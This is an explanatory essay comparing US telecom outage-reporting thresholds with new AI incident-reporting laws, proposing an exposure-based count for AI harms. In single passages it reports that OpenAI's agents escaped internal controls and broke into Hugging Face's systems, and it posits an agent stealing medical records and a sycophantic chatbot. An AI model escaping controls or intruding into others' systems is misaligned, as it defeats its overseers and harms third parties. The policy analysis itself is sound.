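# Designing AI incident reporting thresholds: lessons from telecom outage regulation

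## What outage reporting is and why AI regulators might learn from it

Outage reporting is the duty of communications companies to tell a government regulator about large failures of their networks. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required outage reports from telephone companies since 1992 and has gradually extended the requirement to most other kinds of companies that carry calls. An outage, in this setting, is a significant loss or degradation of users' ability to establish and maintain communications. Telephone companies have small outages all the time, some shorter than a second, but they only have to report those that reach a threshold, a numerical minimum based on both how long the outage lasted and how many people it could have affected.

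Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face their first incident reporting duties. California's began in January 2026, New York's begin in January 2027, and the European Union's take effect in stages. The people who wrote these laws had to decide which failures count, how soon a company must report them, what the report must contain and who may read it. The FCC answered the same questions for telephones a generation ago and has since changed several of its answers. That experience is useful, but AI failures can be much harder to detect and count than telephone outages. A telephone call usually either connects or doesn't, and a company can count the lines attached to a dead switch. AI systems do many different things, and one can give bad advice without triggering an alarm.

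### What a company files, and with whom

Suppose a software fault cuts off 40,000 telephone users for 45 minutes. The company must report the outage because it exceeds the general threshold of 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes). It files three documents through the Network Outage Reporting System (NORS), the FCC's online system for outage reports. The notification is due within 120 minutes of the company determining that the outage is reportable. An initial report is due within three calendar days, and a final report within 30 days of discovery. If the company later finds that the outage fell short of the threshold, it withdraws its filings.

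The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) lists the information common to all three filings: why the event is reportable, when and where it happened, which states it affected, how many customers it potentially affected, and whether it disrupted 911, the US emergency number. The count of potentially affected customers includes people who did not try to use their phones during the outage.

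Outage reports come from providers of wireline, wireless, cable, satellite and internet telephone service, and from operators of Signaling System 7, a network that telephone companies use to set up calls. Large companies file most of the reports. When the FCC revised the rules in 2004, it thought it "practically inconceivable" that a business with 25 or fewer employees would ever have to send one.

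FCC staff read the filings to judge how serious an outage is and to look for trends. Until 2021, the FCC shared the data with only one other government agency, the Department of Homeland Security. Since then, other federal agencies and the states have been able to get access if they show a need to know. The public does not see individual reports. During a hurricane or a large wildfire, the FCC activates a separate system, the Disaster Information Reporting System (DIRS), and companies send daily status reports there instead.

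### How the duty grew

Outage reporting began after major failures of the telephone network. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team (1996), an industry group that worked for an FCC advisory council, recalled that several years of these outages had worried the public. The best known was the failure of AT&T's long-distance service on January 15, 1990, when a software fault spread from switch to switch and blocked calls for about nine hours.

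On April 6, 1992, the FCC began requiring telephone companies to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could have affected more than 50,000 customers. A working group under the Network Reliability Council, an advisory body, recommended lowering the threshold to 30,000 and adding reports of outages at airports, 911 services, nuclear power plants, major military installations and key government facilities. Companies voluntarily began reporting at the lower threshold on June 1, 1992. The FCC wrote it into its rules in an August 1994 order, which also required final reports to include a root cause analysis.

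These early rules had a wide gap. The 1997 text of the FCC's *Notification of service outage* covers local and long-distance telephone companies but exempts satellite and cellular carriers. The 1996 team had considered whether to close this gap. It surveyed the industry, received 39 completed questionnaires, and found that every segment monitored its networks and investigated the causes of major failures, but only the local and long-distance companies shared what they learned with the rest of the industry. The team only encouraged the other segments to set up similar forums or join the existing ones.

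The FCC changed its mind in large part because of September 11, 2001. The collapse of the World Trade Center damaged telephone lines in Lower Manhattan, and reports of cellular outages followed. In August 2004 the FCC adopted a rewrite of its rules, published as *Disruptions to Communications* (2004). The new rules extended mandatory reporting to wireless and satellite providers, applied one common measure of size to all providers, and replaced faxed reports with an electronic form, which became NORS. The FCC's later accounts list cable among the additions of 2004, but the order itself treated cable telephone service as already covered. Companies had been reporting about 200 outages a year, and the FCC expected the new rules to add only a few more.

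By then people were already moving to interconnected Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) service, which the new rules did not mention. It carries calls over the internet and connects them to the ordinary telephone network. At the end of 2010 it accounted for 31 percent of US residential telephone subscriptions and about the same share of 911 calls from home landlines. The FCC had no systematic knowledge of how often the service failed. After a series of significant VoIP outages, the agency extended the reporting duty again, this time to interconnected VoIP, in *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012).

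The 2012 extension covers only the complete loss of VoIP service. The FCC had also proposed covering broadband internet service and degraded service, where the connection is technically up but delay or lost data makes conversation impossible. Industry sharply opposed both, partly because of cost, and the FCC put both off.

Two features of this history are relevant to AI. First, the FCC wrote its rules around named technologies, so each new technology fell outside them until the agency amended the rules. By 2012, close to a third of home telephone subscriptions were not covered. Second, it was much easier to require reports of total failure than of poor performance, because a service that works badly for many people is harder to define and more expensive to monitor than one that has stopped. A good deal of the harm AI might do would come from systems that work badly rather than stop.

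### What the reports are for

Outage reporting was originally meant to improve reliability. Reports gave the industry a shared record of what had gone wrong, including the equipment and software at fault, so that one company could avoid another's failure. Public safety was also an early purpose, since the 1992 changes singled out 911. It became the main argument in 2012, on the grounds that VoIP companies are legally required to connect emergency calls and the FCC needs a way to know whether they do. Homeland security became a purpose after 2001, and in the 2004 rewrite the FCC committed to making every electronic report available to the Department of Homeland Security, in encrypted form, as soon as it arrived.

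Companies have disputed that outage reporting needs a regulator. In 2012, most industry commenters told the FCC that the market already gave them enough reason to keep their networks running. The FCC replied that no single provider has the data to spot trends across the industry, and that competing companies are reluctant to tell one another about their failures. It pointed to 2008, when wireline outages rose sharply. Its staff analyzed the reports, worked with the industry on better practices, and afterwards estimated that 40 percent fewer 911 calls were being lost to such outages. That estimate is the FCC's assessment of its own program, but its argument that providers lack industry-wide data and are reluctant to share what they have does not depend on it.

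That argument seems to apply at least as strongly to AI. The signs of an AI failure may be spread across the developer, the cloud company that runs the model, and the businesses that build products on it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, conclude that no single actor can see all of them. They also cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A telephone company usually learns of a dead switch from the switch's own alarm, but an AI developer may have to wait for someone to complain. This strengthens the case for pooling reports but also makes complete reports harder to get.

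### Incident, hazard and near miss

The FCC could build its rules on the word "outage", whose meaning was fairly settled. AI regulators have no such word. The nearest candidate is "AI incident", and the most influential definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. In their definition an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify:

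- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms but, unlike an AI incident, has not caused one.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused the harm a rule is concerned with but did not. A telephone switch might fail while the network reroutes every call, so no caller notices. A medical chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose to a patient who happens to check with a pharmacist. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, a category that also includes standing risks in a system's design or training.

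The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts an alleged "harm or near harm event" as an incident, so it would include the dangerous dose, which the OECD definition would exclude. Sidhu and colleagues found this disagreement across the field, with most policy definitions requiring actual harm and several of the public databases accepting potential harm. Collections that follow different definitions record different events, so nobody can safely compare their totals. The definition matters even more in a law, because it determines whether a company has to report at all.

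Sidhu and colleagues list further unsettled questions: when one AI incident ends and the next begins, whether a recurring fault is one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads thinly over a great many people. Perset and Aranda allow some room for the last case with the phrase "series of events", which they chose partly because small incidents may accumulate into a serious one. They leave open how much accumulation is enough, and each jurisdiction may set its own standard of seriousness.

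### The AI reporting laws as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents", meaning events that cause certain listed harms. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027 for one group and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission points developers of these models to a code of practice as a practical way to comply, but following it does not give them a legal presumption of compliance.

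California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable kind, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same term and, according to the law firm Davis Polk, takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York opened registration for developers in November 2026. The attorney general announced an enforcement team the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

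In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped internal controls and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two months later, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported that no general US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

The state laws also limit which companies must report, while the FCC's rules cover providers of every size and use the size of an outage to determine which events must be reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require more legislation.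 The FCC's rules similarly did not cover cellular and VoIP companies at first.

### The parts of a reporting system

Telephone and AI reporting rules have the same parts, which a company encounters in roughly the same order. The first is the trigger, meaning any condition that makes an event reportable. Telephone rules usually use a number as the trigger, while AI rules have so far used a kind of event. The trigger starts the time limits for the company's first notice and any fuller account. The next part is the content of the report, especially the root cause, where the failure began, and the contributing factors, which are the other conditions that allowed or worsened it.

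Confidentiality rules then determine who may read the report. The FCC presumes that outage reports are confidential and withholds them from routine public disclosure unless it decides otherwise. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and so does New York, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Compliance means getting companies to file reports even though doing so may embarrass them and help their rivals. The last part is how the regulator uses the reports, from helping in an emergency to finding a fault that several companies share.

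## How telecom rules measure the size of an outage

Under the FCC's general threshold, an outage must last at least 30 minutes and total at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that affects 30,000 users for 30 minutes exactly meets this threshold. The older rule, which the user-minute formula replaced in 2004, used the same user and duration figures.

Under the older rule, whether an outage was reportable depended on how many customers lost service, and its length made no difference once it had lasted half an hour. A failure that cut off 20,000 telephones for a week fell below the threshold. Under the user-minutes formula, a smaller outage becomes reportable if it lasts long enough: 15,000 users for an hour reach the threshold, and so do 1,250 users for 12 hours. The outage must also last at least 30 minutes, however many users it affects. If one million users lose service for 29 minutes,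 the company doesn't have to report it, even though the total of 29 million user-minutes is more than 30 times the threshold.

The minimum excludes many brief faults. When the Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team surveyed the industry in 1995, local and long-distance companies defined an outage as lasting at least anywhere from 50 milliseconds to five minutes, and affecting at least anywhere from one blocked call to 1,000 customers. These companies generally used the FCC's figures to define a major outage, while cellular and satellite companies defined it as the loss of a network node, such as a cell site.

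In 2004 the FCC also began counting users instead of customers, because "customers" was ambiguous. A bank with 5,000 desk phones might count as a single customer. The agency expected the change to increase reporting of outages at large organizations, whose staff the old count had largely missed.

### Potential and actual impact

The main dispute in 2004 was over what to count. Several industry commenters wanted a threshold based on blocked calls, the calls that people attempt and the network fails to carry, which measure an outage's actual impact. The FCC instead chose user-minutes, which measure exposure, meaning everyone the failure could have reached, whether or not they tried to call.

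The FCC wanted outage reports to point it to weak spots in the network, and the hour at which a weak spot fails has little to do with how serious it is. If a switch serving 40,000 numbers fails for 40 minutes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, perhaps a few hundred people will try to call. The same fault at 10 a.m. on Monday might block thousands of calls, but the company would need to make the same repair. The agency did not plan to rank outages by their actual effect, so it had little use for an exact measure of it.

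Blocked calls were also hard to measure, because a mobile switch that is dead or overloaded can't count the calls it turns away. A company could estimate them from past traffic, but that leaves out many visitors from other areas and people who keep a phone only for emergencies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, so many people called at once that several wireless networks overloaded, and an estimate based on normal use would have been far too low.

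The companies' argument has some merit, though. A threshold based on exposure produces reports about failures that hardly anyone noticed, and those reports take work to write and read. AT&T was still making a version of this argument when the FCC revised its measures in 2016. It objected that the amount of failed line capacity does not necessarily show how customers were affected, and it wanted the agency to focus on events that affected their service.

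Whether exposure is the right measure depends on what the reports are for. It is the better measure for finding equipment that could fail at a worse hour. The FCC wanted the reports mainly for prevention, and its choice seems sound for that purpose. But exposure is a poor measure of harm because it counts people who slept through the outage, so a year's total of user-minutes would not show how much communication people lost.

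The FCC kept blocked calls as the measure for tandem switches and for the Signaling System 7 networks that set up calls. Tandem switches connect other switches to one another, so they have few or no subscribers of their own to count. The threshold is 90,000 blocked calls. If the company can't count blocked calls as they happen, it uses the number of calls the equipment carried at the same time on the same day of the week, within the previous 90 days, and the threshold is 30,000. The FCC set the first figure at three times the second because callers redial about three times on average when they can't get through.

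Some signaling providers can't see calls, so they count lost signaling messages instead. The rules treat 500,000 lost messages as equivalent to 90,000 blocked calls, because each attempted call generates between five and six messages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, a company that can't obtain any traffic data, even after a detailed investigation, must still report the outage. This removes one incentive to measure badly, since a company can't avoid reporting by having no figures.

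This exception is somewhat inconsistent with the FCC's main argument. A tandem switch that fails at 3 a.m. may block too few calls to reach the threshold, although the same failure at 10 a.m. would be reportable. Sprint proposed weakening the test further by counting only the calls blocked in the first 30 minutes, but the FCC refused. It replied that most outages reported under the test came from cable failures, which can last for hours or days.

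### How companies estimate the number of users

A company can look up how long an outage lasted but often can't directly count the people affected, so the FCC lets each kind of provider count something it can observe. The table shows the main measures in the Code of Federal Regulations, as amended through January 2024. Each applies only to outages that last at least 30 minutes. An OC3 is a standard size of fiber-optic line.

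| Service | What the company counts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wireline and cable telephone | Telephone numbers | 900,000 user-minutes |
| Wireless telephone | Disabled cell sites × average users per site | 900,000 user-minutes |
| Mobile switching centers | Failure of the center itself | Any such failure |
| Paging | Users assigned to a failed switch | 900,000 user-minutes |
| Interconnected VoIP | Users with a complete loss of service | 900,000 user-minutes |
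| Tandem switches and Signaling System 7 | Blocked calls | 90,000 calls |
| High-capacity lines | Line capacity × minutes | 667 OC3 minutes |
| Satellite operators | Failed equipment, such as a transponder or a whole satellite | Any such failure |

Outage size is easiest to measure for ordinary wireline service. The FCC first proposed counting assigned telephone numbers, including those not yet working because the customer's order is still pending. Commenters pointed out that this would slightly overcount users, so the FCC let companies count working numbers instead if they know them. An industry association complained that the data on assigned numbers were out of date and hard to use. The FCC was not persuaded, because a company must track the numbers on each switch to route calls to them.

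Counting physical lines would have been simpler but much less accurate. An office switchboard can serve hundreds of desks through a few lines, because only some of the staff are on the phone at once. Even a count of telephone numbers can be too low for an office, since some desks don't have their own number.

Wireless outages are harder to measure because users move. In 2004 the FCC based its estimate of affected users on the capacity of the mobile switching center, which connects calls for a group of cell sites. Companies multiplied the number of calls the switch could handle at once by a fixed ratio, on the assumption that only a fraction of users call at any moment. The FCC had proposed a ratio of 10 but settled on 8, so a switch that could handle 3,750 calls at once counted as 30,000 users.

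The FCC lowered the ratio from 10 to 8 because it changed its assumption about how people used mobile phones. In its proposal, it had assumed that a wireless user placed half as much load on a switch as a typical wireline user, partly because people kept calls short to save their batteries and partly because calls dropped where coverage was poor. By the time of the final order, the FCC had evidence that more people were replacing their home phones entirely with mobile phones. If each person talks more, the same switch can serve fewer people. The agency checked the new ratio against normal engineering practice, which is to design wireless networks to block no more than 2 percent of calls in the busiest hour.

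The ratio mattered mostly for partial failures, because any 30-minute failure of an entire mobile switching center was reportable anyway. If a switch lost capacity for 1,875 calls, the company multiplied that by 8 to get 15,000 users, and the outage became reportable after an hour. Small rural carriers argued that a ratio of 8 would overstate their users. The FCC disagreed, but told its engineering office to monitor whether the ratio needed to change.

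The capacity figure caused more trouble than the ratio. As networks changed, companies came to measure a switch's call capacity in different ways, so two similar outages could produce different user counts. In the Federal Register (2015), the FCC proposed two possible replacements. A company could multiply the number of failed cell sites by its average number of users per site, or it could count the phones registered at each failed site when the outage began.

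The second option sounds more accurate, but every company that commented on it opposed it. They told the FCC that it would be complicated and potentially costly, and that the database it relied on was being phased out. In 2016 the agency adopted the average. A company with 10 million users and 5,000 large cell sites now assumes 2,000 users at each site. If 15 sites fail, it counts 30,000 users and has to report after 30 minutes. If one site fails, it has to report after seven and a half hours.

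The average makes reports consistent but less accurate for any particular place. A failed site beside a busy railway station counts the same as one on a quiet road. The formula also leaves out small cells, the low-power sites that fill in coverage in crowded areas, though the FCC acknowledged that it might have to revisit this as small cells carried more traffic. The FCC refused to let companies choose their own methods. T-Mobile had suggested using real-time data where a company had them, but the agency expected only a few companies to do so, which would have made reports inconsistent again.

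For some services, the FCC partly gave up on estimating how many users an outage affects. A pager message goes through one central switch, then to many transmitters. If the switch fails, every user assigned to it is affected. If one transmitter fails, nobody knows how many users were nearby, and another transmitter may have delivered the message anyway. The FCC therefore applies the threshold only to switch failures. Many satellite operators don't know who is using a given transponder (the equipment on a satellite that relays signals), so they report the failure of the transponder itself.

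Some VoIP companies' calls travel over broadband networks that belong to other companies. Vonage, one of these VoIP companies, argued that it could not monitor those networks. The FCC answered in *Proposed Extension of Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012) that such a company can still tell when its system loses contact with its customers' devices. It can count the disconnected users without knowing where the fault is, and can record the cause as outside its control.

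### Measuring lines that carry many services

A count of telephone users can miss most of the traffic on a large communications line. After the damage at the World Trade Center in 2001, Verizon reported about 300,000 telephone lines out of service, along with data circuits equivalent to another 3.6 million lines. Those circuits might carry card payments, air traffic control or transfers between banks.

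The FCC responded by measuring the capacity of the failed lines. Its unit in 2004 was the DS3, a digital line with room for 672 voice channels. An outage became reportable at 1,350 DS3 minutes, for example, 45 lines out for half an hour or one line out for 22.5 hours. The threshold was the same regardless of what the lines were carrying or how full they were. Companies suggested excluding lines with less than a tenth of their capacity in use, but the FCC answered that a line's operator often can't tell how much of it is in use.

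The DS3 threshold was meant to match 900,000 user-minutes, assuming that one DS3 line served 667 telephone users. By 2015 the FCC thought that assumption was out of date. Internet telephone calls use more capacity, about 100 kilobits per second each, so the agency estimated in the Federal Register that a DS3 could serve only 450 users. At 450 users per line, 900,000 user-minutes is 2,000 DS3 minutes. An OC3 line has the capacity of three DS3s, so the FCC adopted the equivalent threshold of 667 OC3 minutes in 2016. A single OC3 line now has to be out for a little over 11 hours to reach it.

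The industry mostly supported a higher threshold but disagreed about how high. AT&T suggested OC12 lines, which are four times as large as OC3, and CenturyLink wanted something larger still. The FCC stayed with OC3 because small and medium-sized businesses often connect through lines of that size, and a threshold above OC3 could have hidden their outages. Comcast wanted to drop named line types and set the threshold in bandwidth, for example one gigabit lost for 30 minutes. The agency thought the idea had merit but needed more study.

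Comcast's proposal addressed a weakness in the rule. A DS3 was a major line in 2004 and a fairly minor one ten years later, but the threshold stayed the same. A measure in units of bandwidth would not depend on one kind of equipment, although someone would still have to raise the threshold as networks grew.

### Setting the threshold, and the reports that followed

A threshold of 900,000 user-minutes is much easier to reach in a city than in a small town. If a town has 5,000 telephone users, all of them must be without service for three hours before the company has to report. In a village with 500 users, the outage must last 30 hours. The staff of the Kansas Corporation Commission, a state regulator, asked for a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes to capture rural outages. The company would then have had to report the town's outage after 30 minutes and the village's after five hours.

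The FCC refused, although it agreed that communications are "particularly vital" in rural areas, where emergency help is farther away. It thought the new formula might already bring in more reports from rural areas if service there was less reliable. It had also tried a lower threshold. Since 1994 it had required companies to report fires that put 1,000 or more lines out of service for 30 minutes. They filed only a few reports, mostly about very minor outages, and the FCC abolished the requirement in 2004 without opposition. But a small fire in a city is not much like the loss of a whole town's telephones, so this experience is weak evidence about rural outages.

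The question came up again in 2015, when the FCC asked in the Federal Register whether wireless companies should report any outage that covered a certain share of an area, however few people lived there. One possible threshold was 5 percent of a company's advertised coverage area. The agency estimated that a geographic test would add 1,841 reports a year. Of about 302,000 cell sites nationwide, it counted the 2.7 percent in counties where a company had 15 or fewer sites, and assumed that each had a 22.6 percent chance of an outage in a given year. At two staff hours per outage and $80 an hour, the reports would cost the industry $294,560 a year. The Code of Federal Regulations, as amended through January 2024, contains no such test for wireless outages.

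The FCC's earlier forecasts give some reason to be careful with estimates of this kind. In 2004, the FCC expected only a few more reports than the usual 200 a year, and forecast more loosely that the total would be substantially less than 1,000. It also expected the number of companies filing reports to rise from 17 by perhaps half, or at most to double, and thought it highly unlikely that more than 52 would file.

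Both forecasts for the number of reports were far too low. In 2013 companies filed 2,835 reports about high-capacity lines that would not have met the threshold the FCC later adopted. Of these, 2,208 involved no line as large as an OC3, and the other 627 fell short of 667 OC3 minutes. These reports of minor line failures alone were nearly three times the higher forecast. An official paperwork estimate in the Federal Register later put the total at 15,783 responses a year from 1,100 companies and other organizations. This figure is not directly comparable with the 200 reports of 2004, because it is an estimate rather than a count and the rules by then also covered VoIP. It does suggest that the forecast of 52 companies was also far too low.

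Much of the excess reporting came from a threshold that had stayed the same as lines grew larger. The FCC had set it at 1,350 DS3 minutes to capture major failures, but after ten years it was capturing minor ones. Raising the threshold was expected to save companies $453,600 a year, which is not a large sum for an industry of that size. The more serious problem for the FCC was probably the staff time spent on reports that it said had become unhelpful for analyzing outages.

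The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of outages. Several companies may report the same cut cable, which the FCC accepts because each report shows how the failure affected a different network. Disasters lower the count, because the FCC suspends NORS filing for companies that report on time to DIRS. A year with several large hurricanes could therefore look better in the NORS figures than it was.

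### Thresholds in Europe and Japan

Some regulators set the threshold as a share of users instead of a fixed number. In 2014 guidance, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, asked national regulators to pass on reports of outages that lasted more than an hour and affected more than 15 percent of a service's users in their country. The percentage fell in steps for longer outages, down to 1 percent after eight hours. One percent is 5,000 people in a country with 500,000 users and 500,000 people in a country with 50 million. A share of users therefore works better than a fixed number for small countries, but in large ones it can exclude outages that affect a great many people. The EU moved telecom incident reporting under a different law in 2024, so companies there may now face different thresholds.

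Japan sets different thresholds for different services. Under rules it introduced in 2015, a voice service that handles emergency calls has to report an outage that affects 30,000 users for an hour. For a voice service without emergency calls, the threshold is 30,000 users for two hours or 100,000 users for one hour. For free internet services, it is one million users for 12 hours or 100,000 for 24 hours. These thresholds reflect a judgment about how much people depend on each service. The American rules mostly account for that dependence through separate triggers for places such as 911 centers and airports, rather than in their formula.

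### Outages the American formula misses

Some serious failures never reach the American thresholds because they come in short episodes. A fault might cut off a million people for 20 minutes several times a day, but no single outage would last the required 30 minutes, and the wording of the rule provides no way to add the episodes together.

A service can also become unusable without stopping. The FCC had proposed a VoIP threshold based partly on packet loss, the share of data that never arrives. Under one version, a company would have had to report an average loss of more than 1 percent for 30,000 users over 30 minutes. An industry group replied that calls become seriously impaired only at a loss of 5 to 7 percent. The National Emergency Number Association, which represents people who work on 911 services, agreed with companies that the rule should cover actual interruptions. But it warned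 of "soft outages", in which customers technically have service but can't use it effectively.

The disagreement over packet loss helps explain why the FCC settled for counting only complete loss of service in 2012. To set a threshold for poor quality, a regulator has to pick a point on a scale, and engineers may disagree about where that point should be. But a regulator that counts only complete loss may not learn about some failures that matter a good deal to customers. In March 2010, for example, Comcast's telephone and internet customers in Nashville and Atlanta had severely degraded service for at least two hours. Under the 2012 rule, customers whose calls were very bad but who had not lost service completely would not count toward the threshold.

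After a disaster, many wireless calls can also fail because too many people are calling at once, even though all the equipment is working. In 2015, the FCC thought this congestion might not count as a "failure or degradation" of the network, and it proposed in the Federal Register that companies report it. It estimated that this would add 420 reports a year, assuming that wireless networks block calls about as often as the lines between telephone switches do. The wireless thresholds in the Code of Federal Regulations, as amended through January 2024, include no measure of congestion.

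Broadband internet is the largest gap. The FCC put off covering it in 2012, and it is still missing from the Congressional Research Service's list of covered services. If a fault cuts off a million homes from the web for a day but leaves their telephones working, none of those homes count under the user-minute formula. The FCC may still receive a report if the fault disables enough high-capacity lines, because the OC3 measure applies regardless of what the lines carry. BellSouth objected in 2004 that measuring lines this way would indirectly regulate the internet. The FCC answered that companies would find it almost impossible to check every service on every failed line before reporting. A broadband outage caused by a software fault that leaves the lines intact can still go unreported.

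## Why counting users and minutes works poorly for AI harms

The user-minute formula relies on four assumptions about telephone failures. The service is either up or down. Each failure has a start and an end. Losing a minute of service harms one user about as much as another, so a regulator can add the minutes together. And the company that runs the network can detect the loss. None of these is exactly true of telephones. A missed call to 911, for example, matters more than a missed call to a friend. But they are close enough to true for the formula to work for telephones, which isn't the case for many AI failures.

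### AI service outages

The telecom formula works well for outages of AI services. On July 14, 2026, some people could not load ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on the web between about 4:39 and 5:19 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage to a configuration change that sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. The outage lasted 40 minutes, so it would have met the telecom threshold if it affected at least 22,500 users.

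A second incident, on July 25, is a little harder to score because it could count as one outage or two. An incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI products for 51 minutes. Engineers removed the update, but an automated system installed it again and caused another disruption of 34 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). If 15,000 users lost service both times, a single 85-minute outage would exceed the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes, but neither disruption would reach it alone.

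OpenAI's accounts of both outages refer only to "some users", but a company that can see requests failing should be able to estimate how many were affected. A regulator could adopt the telecom rules for AI outages with few changes. But most of the harms that AI laws are meant to address can happen while the service is running normally.

### Faults in a service that is still running

In March and April 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, work worse for some users, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4, the company reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, so it seemed forgetful. It fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it told the model to write shorter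 answers, which made its code worse, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Claude Code was never down during these weeks. A regulator could treat the episode as three failures lasting 34, 15 and 4 days, or as one failure lasting 47 days with a gap in the middle. It is also debatable whether the March 4 change was a failure, because Anthropic made it deliberately, to shorten long waits, and told users about it. One of the company's evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop in performance for the shorter answers, but the user-minute formula cannot account for service that is slightly worse.

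Anthropic also had trouble detecting the problem. Complaints began in early March, but at first they were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the faults. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. Anthropic says that feedback and specific examples from users made the fixes possible.

Microsoft has had similar trouble. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Some of the difference probably arose because the generative AI services were less mature, since 45.9 percent were still in development or preview and many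 of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. Better monitors may narrow the gap. But 14.5 percent of the serious incidents studied in depth involved invalid output from the model, which users often had to point out. A wrong answer can pass a typical monitor, which checks whether a service responds quickly and without errors.

The user-minute formula can greatly overstate the harm from an AI failure. In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a faulty version of a chatbot, and 50 million people use it for four days before it is withdrawn. Four days is 5,760 minutes, so the failure scores 288 billion user-minutes, or 320,000 times the telecom threshold. But if the fault was that the chatbot praised people's ideas too warmly, it may have harmed few of them.

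In the other invented case, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into one company's network and spends ten hours copying medical records. If the company counts as one user, the break-in scores 600 user-minutes, which is 1,500 times below the threshold. The agent would have to stay in the network for 625 days to reach it. The score also depends on who counts as a user. If each of the 100,000 patients in the records counts, the break-in scores 60 million user-minutes, well over the threshold. But the patients never used the agent, and they lost no service during those ten hours.

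A different threshold would not solve this. To capture the break-in as a failure affecting one user, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to 600 user-minutes, and a company would then have to report a faulty chatbot that ten people used for an hour. The problem is mostly with counting minutes, because a telephone outage harms users for as long as it lasts, while a chatbot usually harms people in particular conversations.

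### Estimating the number of serious failures

A better measure for AI would keep the FCC's idea of exposure but count occasions instead of minutes. An occasion might be a conversation, a medical recommendation or a task given to an agent. The regulator could then estimate the number of serious failures:

serious failures = exposures × failure rate × share of failures that are serious

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000, and 5 percent of those cases lead to serious harm. That makes 100 failures, 5 of which lead to serious harm.

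This formula gives more sensible results for the two invented cases. If the 50 million chatbot users each had three conversations a day for four days, there were 600 million exposures. With the same failure rate and the same share of serious cases, the faulty version caused 300 serious failures, while the break-in counts as one. The chatbot now scores 300 times as high as the break-in, down from 480 million times under the user-minute formula. The new formula still treats all serious failures as equal, so a large theft of medical records counts the same as one person's injury.

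Different people hold the information needed for each factor.

| Factor | Who is likely to have the data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | The company running the model | It may not know what other businesses use the model for |
| Failure rate | The same company, if it keeps and checks conversations | Failures are rare and hard to recognize |
| Share that are serious | Users, families, hospitals, employers, police | The harm happens after the conversation ends |

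Exposures are the easiest to estimate. If the company's count of conversations is off by 10 percent, the result in the example stays between 4.5 and 5.5 serious failures. But the failure rate might plausibly be ten times higher or lower than the company's best estimate, which would give anything from 0.5 to 50. If the share of serious cases could also be anywhere from 1 to 20 percent, the range widens to between 0.1 and 200. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could choose a figure from the low end of each range and defend it.

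A regulator could instead require companies to use the high end of their range. A company with poor measurements would then have to report more often, which would give it a reason to improve them. Similarly, the FCC requires a company to report an outage when it can't obtain any traffic data.

The failure rate is so uncertain partly because of false alarms. Companies use automated classifiers to search for dangerous conversations, since nobody can read millions of them. In the example, 100 of the 10 million conversations are real failures. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99 percent of the flagged conversations would be harmless. The company could correct for this by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. Finding the failures the classifier missed is harder, because they are scattered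 among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the figures significantly. The two rates are also easy to misuse, since a company that multiplied its number of messages by the rate for users would get a count of such messages seven times too high. Both rates measure signs of the user's state, and the user may have been ill before opening ChatGPT, so they don't count the model's failures.

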